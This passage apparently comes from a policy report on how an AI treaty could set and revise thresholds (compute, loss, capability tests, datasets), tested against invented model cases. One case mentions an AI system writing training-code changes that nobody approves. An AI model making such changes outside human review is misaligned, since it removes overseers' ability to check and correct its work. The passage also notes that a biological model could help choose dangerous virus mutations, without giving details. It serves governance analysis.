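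**An efficient model with heavy reinforcement learning.** A state laboratory trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and then uses another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning. The work takes seven weeks on 4,000 H100s and would cost about $9 million at rental prices. An AI system writes many of the changes to the training code, and nobody approves them. The loss is an unremarkable 0.19 per byte, but the model scores 182 and more than doubles novices' success in the biology test.

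**A small biological model.** A university group trains a three-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of genetic sequences. This takes 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about a month on eight H100s. The group then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 new measurements of how mutations change the way a virus spreads. The model cannot process English text, but a virologist could use it to choose dangerous mutations.

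| Entry | Very large run | Efficient model | Biological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Compute above 10²³ FLOP, mainly biological data | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100s | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| Loss below 0.17 per byte | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Capability index above 180 | Misses | Catches | Misses |
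| Biology test with novices | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Named weights and their descendants | Only once listed | Only once listed | Only once listed |
| Unapproved AI changes in runs above 10²² FLOP | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| New data on how mutations affect a virus | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Organisation spending over $1 billion | Catches | Misses | Misses |

If the biology test is accurate for the first two systems, the compute, loss and company entries all cover the less dangerous one and miss the more dangerous one. These cases are meant to expose gaps, so they don't show how often each mistake would happen. A very large run will often produce a very capable model, which the same entries would be correct to cover.

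The efficient model shows why the first stage matters. Its biology test result would put it on the list, but a treaty that required the test only for models above 10²⁵ FLOP would miss it. Lowering the filter to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would subject the model to the test. Inspectors might also find it through the cluster entry, if they noticed that 4,000 registered chips had been busy for seven weeks and asked why. The EU could list the model only by designating it, and only if the laboratory put it on the European market, because the act excludes models still in research.

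Only the dataset entry covers the biological model. The novice test does not cover it because a novice would not know what to do with it, and the act's rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues recognise this gap in their definition of frontier AI, which relies on general benchmarks. One answer they suggest is to set one threshold for general ability and others for particular risks, so that meeting any one of them is enough.

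### Four ways to revise a number

A **fixed number** stays in place until the committee amends it. Developers can plan around it, but any delay in amending it helps those who benefit from the old figure. The EU's threshold has not changed in three years.

A threshold **tied to the frontier** changes without a vote. Erben and colleagues would use compute to identify the ten to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of ability becomes harder as methods improve. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks. Under that definition, if the best model scores 190 and the best score rises by 16.6 points a year, the threshold is about 173, and both general models in the example are above it. A year later the threshold is 190 and neither is above it, although the efficient one can help a novice as much as before.

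A frontier rule therefore suits a duty to report, since inspectors mainly need to hear about models they have not seen before. It works badly for a ban, because a dangerous model would become legal once it was old enough. The rule also depends on the pace of progress. If the yearly gain fell to five points, the line would jump to 185 and cover only models very close to the best. Developers would also find it hard to plan, since a rival's release could move their model on or off the list.

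An **expiry date** forces the committee to review an entry. In January 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of certain software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, under a temporary classification that lapses after a year unless officials extend it. They extended it in 2021 and again in 2022. One government can do that easily, but in a treaty that needs consensus, a state that disliked an entry could refuse to renew it. Drafters could avoid this by letting the compute threshold expire instead of the entry. If the committee failed to agree on a new threshold, the old one would fall to a third of its value. States that wanted a looser rule would then have to win a vote, because a stalemate would tighten it.

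**Recalibration** connects a compute threshold to test results. Each year the committee finds the smallest amount of training compute with which any known model has passed a capability test, then sets the threshold some way below it. The margin has to cover all the progress that developers will make before the next figure takes effect:

threshold = smallest passing compute / *g*ᵗ

Here *g* is the yearly gain in training efficiency and *t* is the time in years from the measurement until the next revision takes effect. If the committee measures once a year and each change takes nine months, *t* is 1.75. The committee should then divide by about seven if the gain is threefold, or by 23 if it is sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimated. If a change took two months, *t* would be about 1.17, and dividing by four for the threefold gain or eight for the sixfold gain would be enough. A slower procedure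 therefore makes the rule stricter for everyone, because the committee has to allow for its own delay.

Recalibration has its own weaknesses. A distilled model can pass a test after very little training of its own, so the committee would have to include the compute of the stronger model it learned from or leave distilled models out of the calculation. Developers whose models are far above the threshold also have a new reason to exaggerate their compute, because they lose nothing by it and it helps keep next year's threshold high. The committee learns only from models it has tested, so it would set the threshold too high if the most efficient developer was hiding from it.

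The best rule depends on what makes the entry go out of date.

| Unit | What changes | A revision rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute or cluster size | The same computing gives more ability | Yearly recalibration, with an automatic cut if the committee cannot agree |
| Pretraining loss | Post-training adds ability at the same loss | Yearly recalibration against an index |
| Capability index | The best models soon pass any fixed score | A frontier line for reports and a fixed score for bans |
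| Capability test | Tasks leak or become too easy | New tasks every year, with the same pass mark |
| Weights | New versions appear and some files become public | Additions at any time, and a review once a file is public |
| Training method | Developers move on to other methods | Expiry, so that supporters have to justify renewal |
| Dataset | Models learn to do without the listed data | Review by data type, with suspension in an emergency |
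| Company spending | Computing gets cheaper | A yearly adjustment for the price of computing |

### A combined entry

An entry that joined several of these units, with its own revision rule, might read:

A developer must notify the treaty body and submit a model for testing if the model took more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, scores higher than every model publicly available 12 months earlier, learned from a listed dataset, or is named by a majority of the expert panel. The treaty body chooses tests suited to the model. If the model passes any of them, the developer may run it only under a licence. Each January the treaty body resets the compute threshold to one-tenth of the least compute used to train any known model that has passed a test. If it has not done so by 1 March, the threshold falls to one-third of its previous value. The pass marks change only by amendment.

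All three invented systems would reach the testing stage. The very large run would probably have no further duties after testing. The biological model would need a test designed for experts, such as predicting the results of unpublished laboratory work, so the treaty body has to be able to choose the test.

The revision rule could soon cover more models than testers can examine. Once the efficient model has passed its test with 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute threshold drops to 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $1 million at rental prices. Two more years of threefold gains would bring that cost to around $100,000, even if chips became no cheaper, and thousands of organisations could be over the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to be ready to replace a metric as well as update its value. A treaty could apply this advice by requiring the committee to propose a different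 first filter if notifications exceed a set number, say 500 a year.
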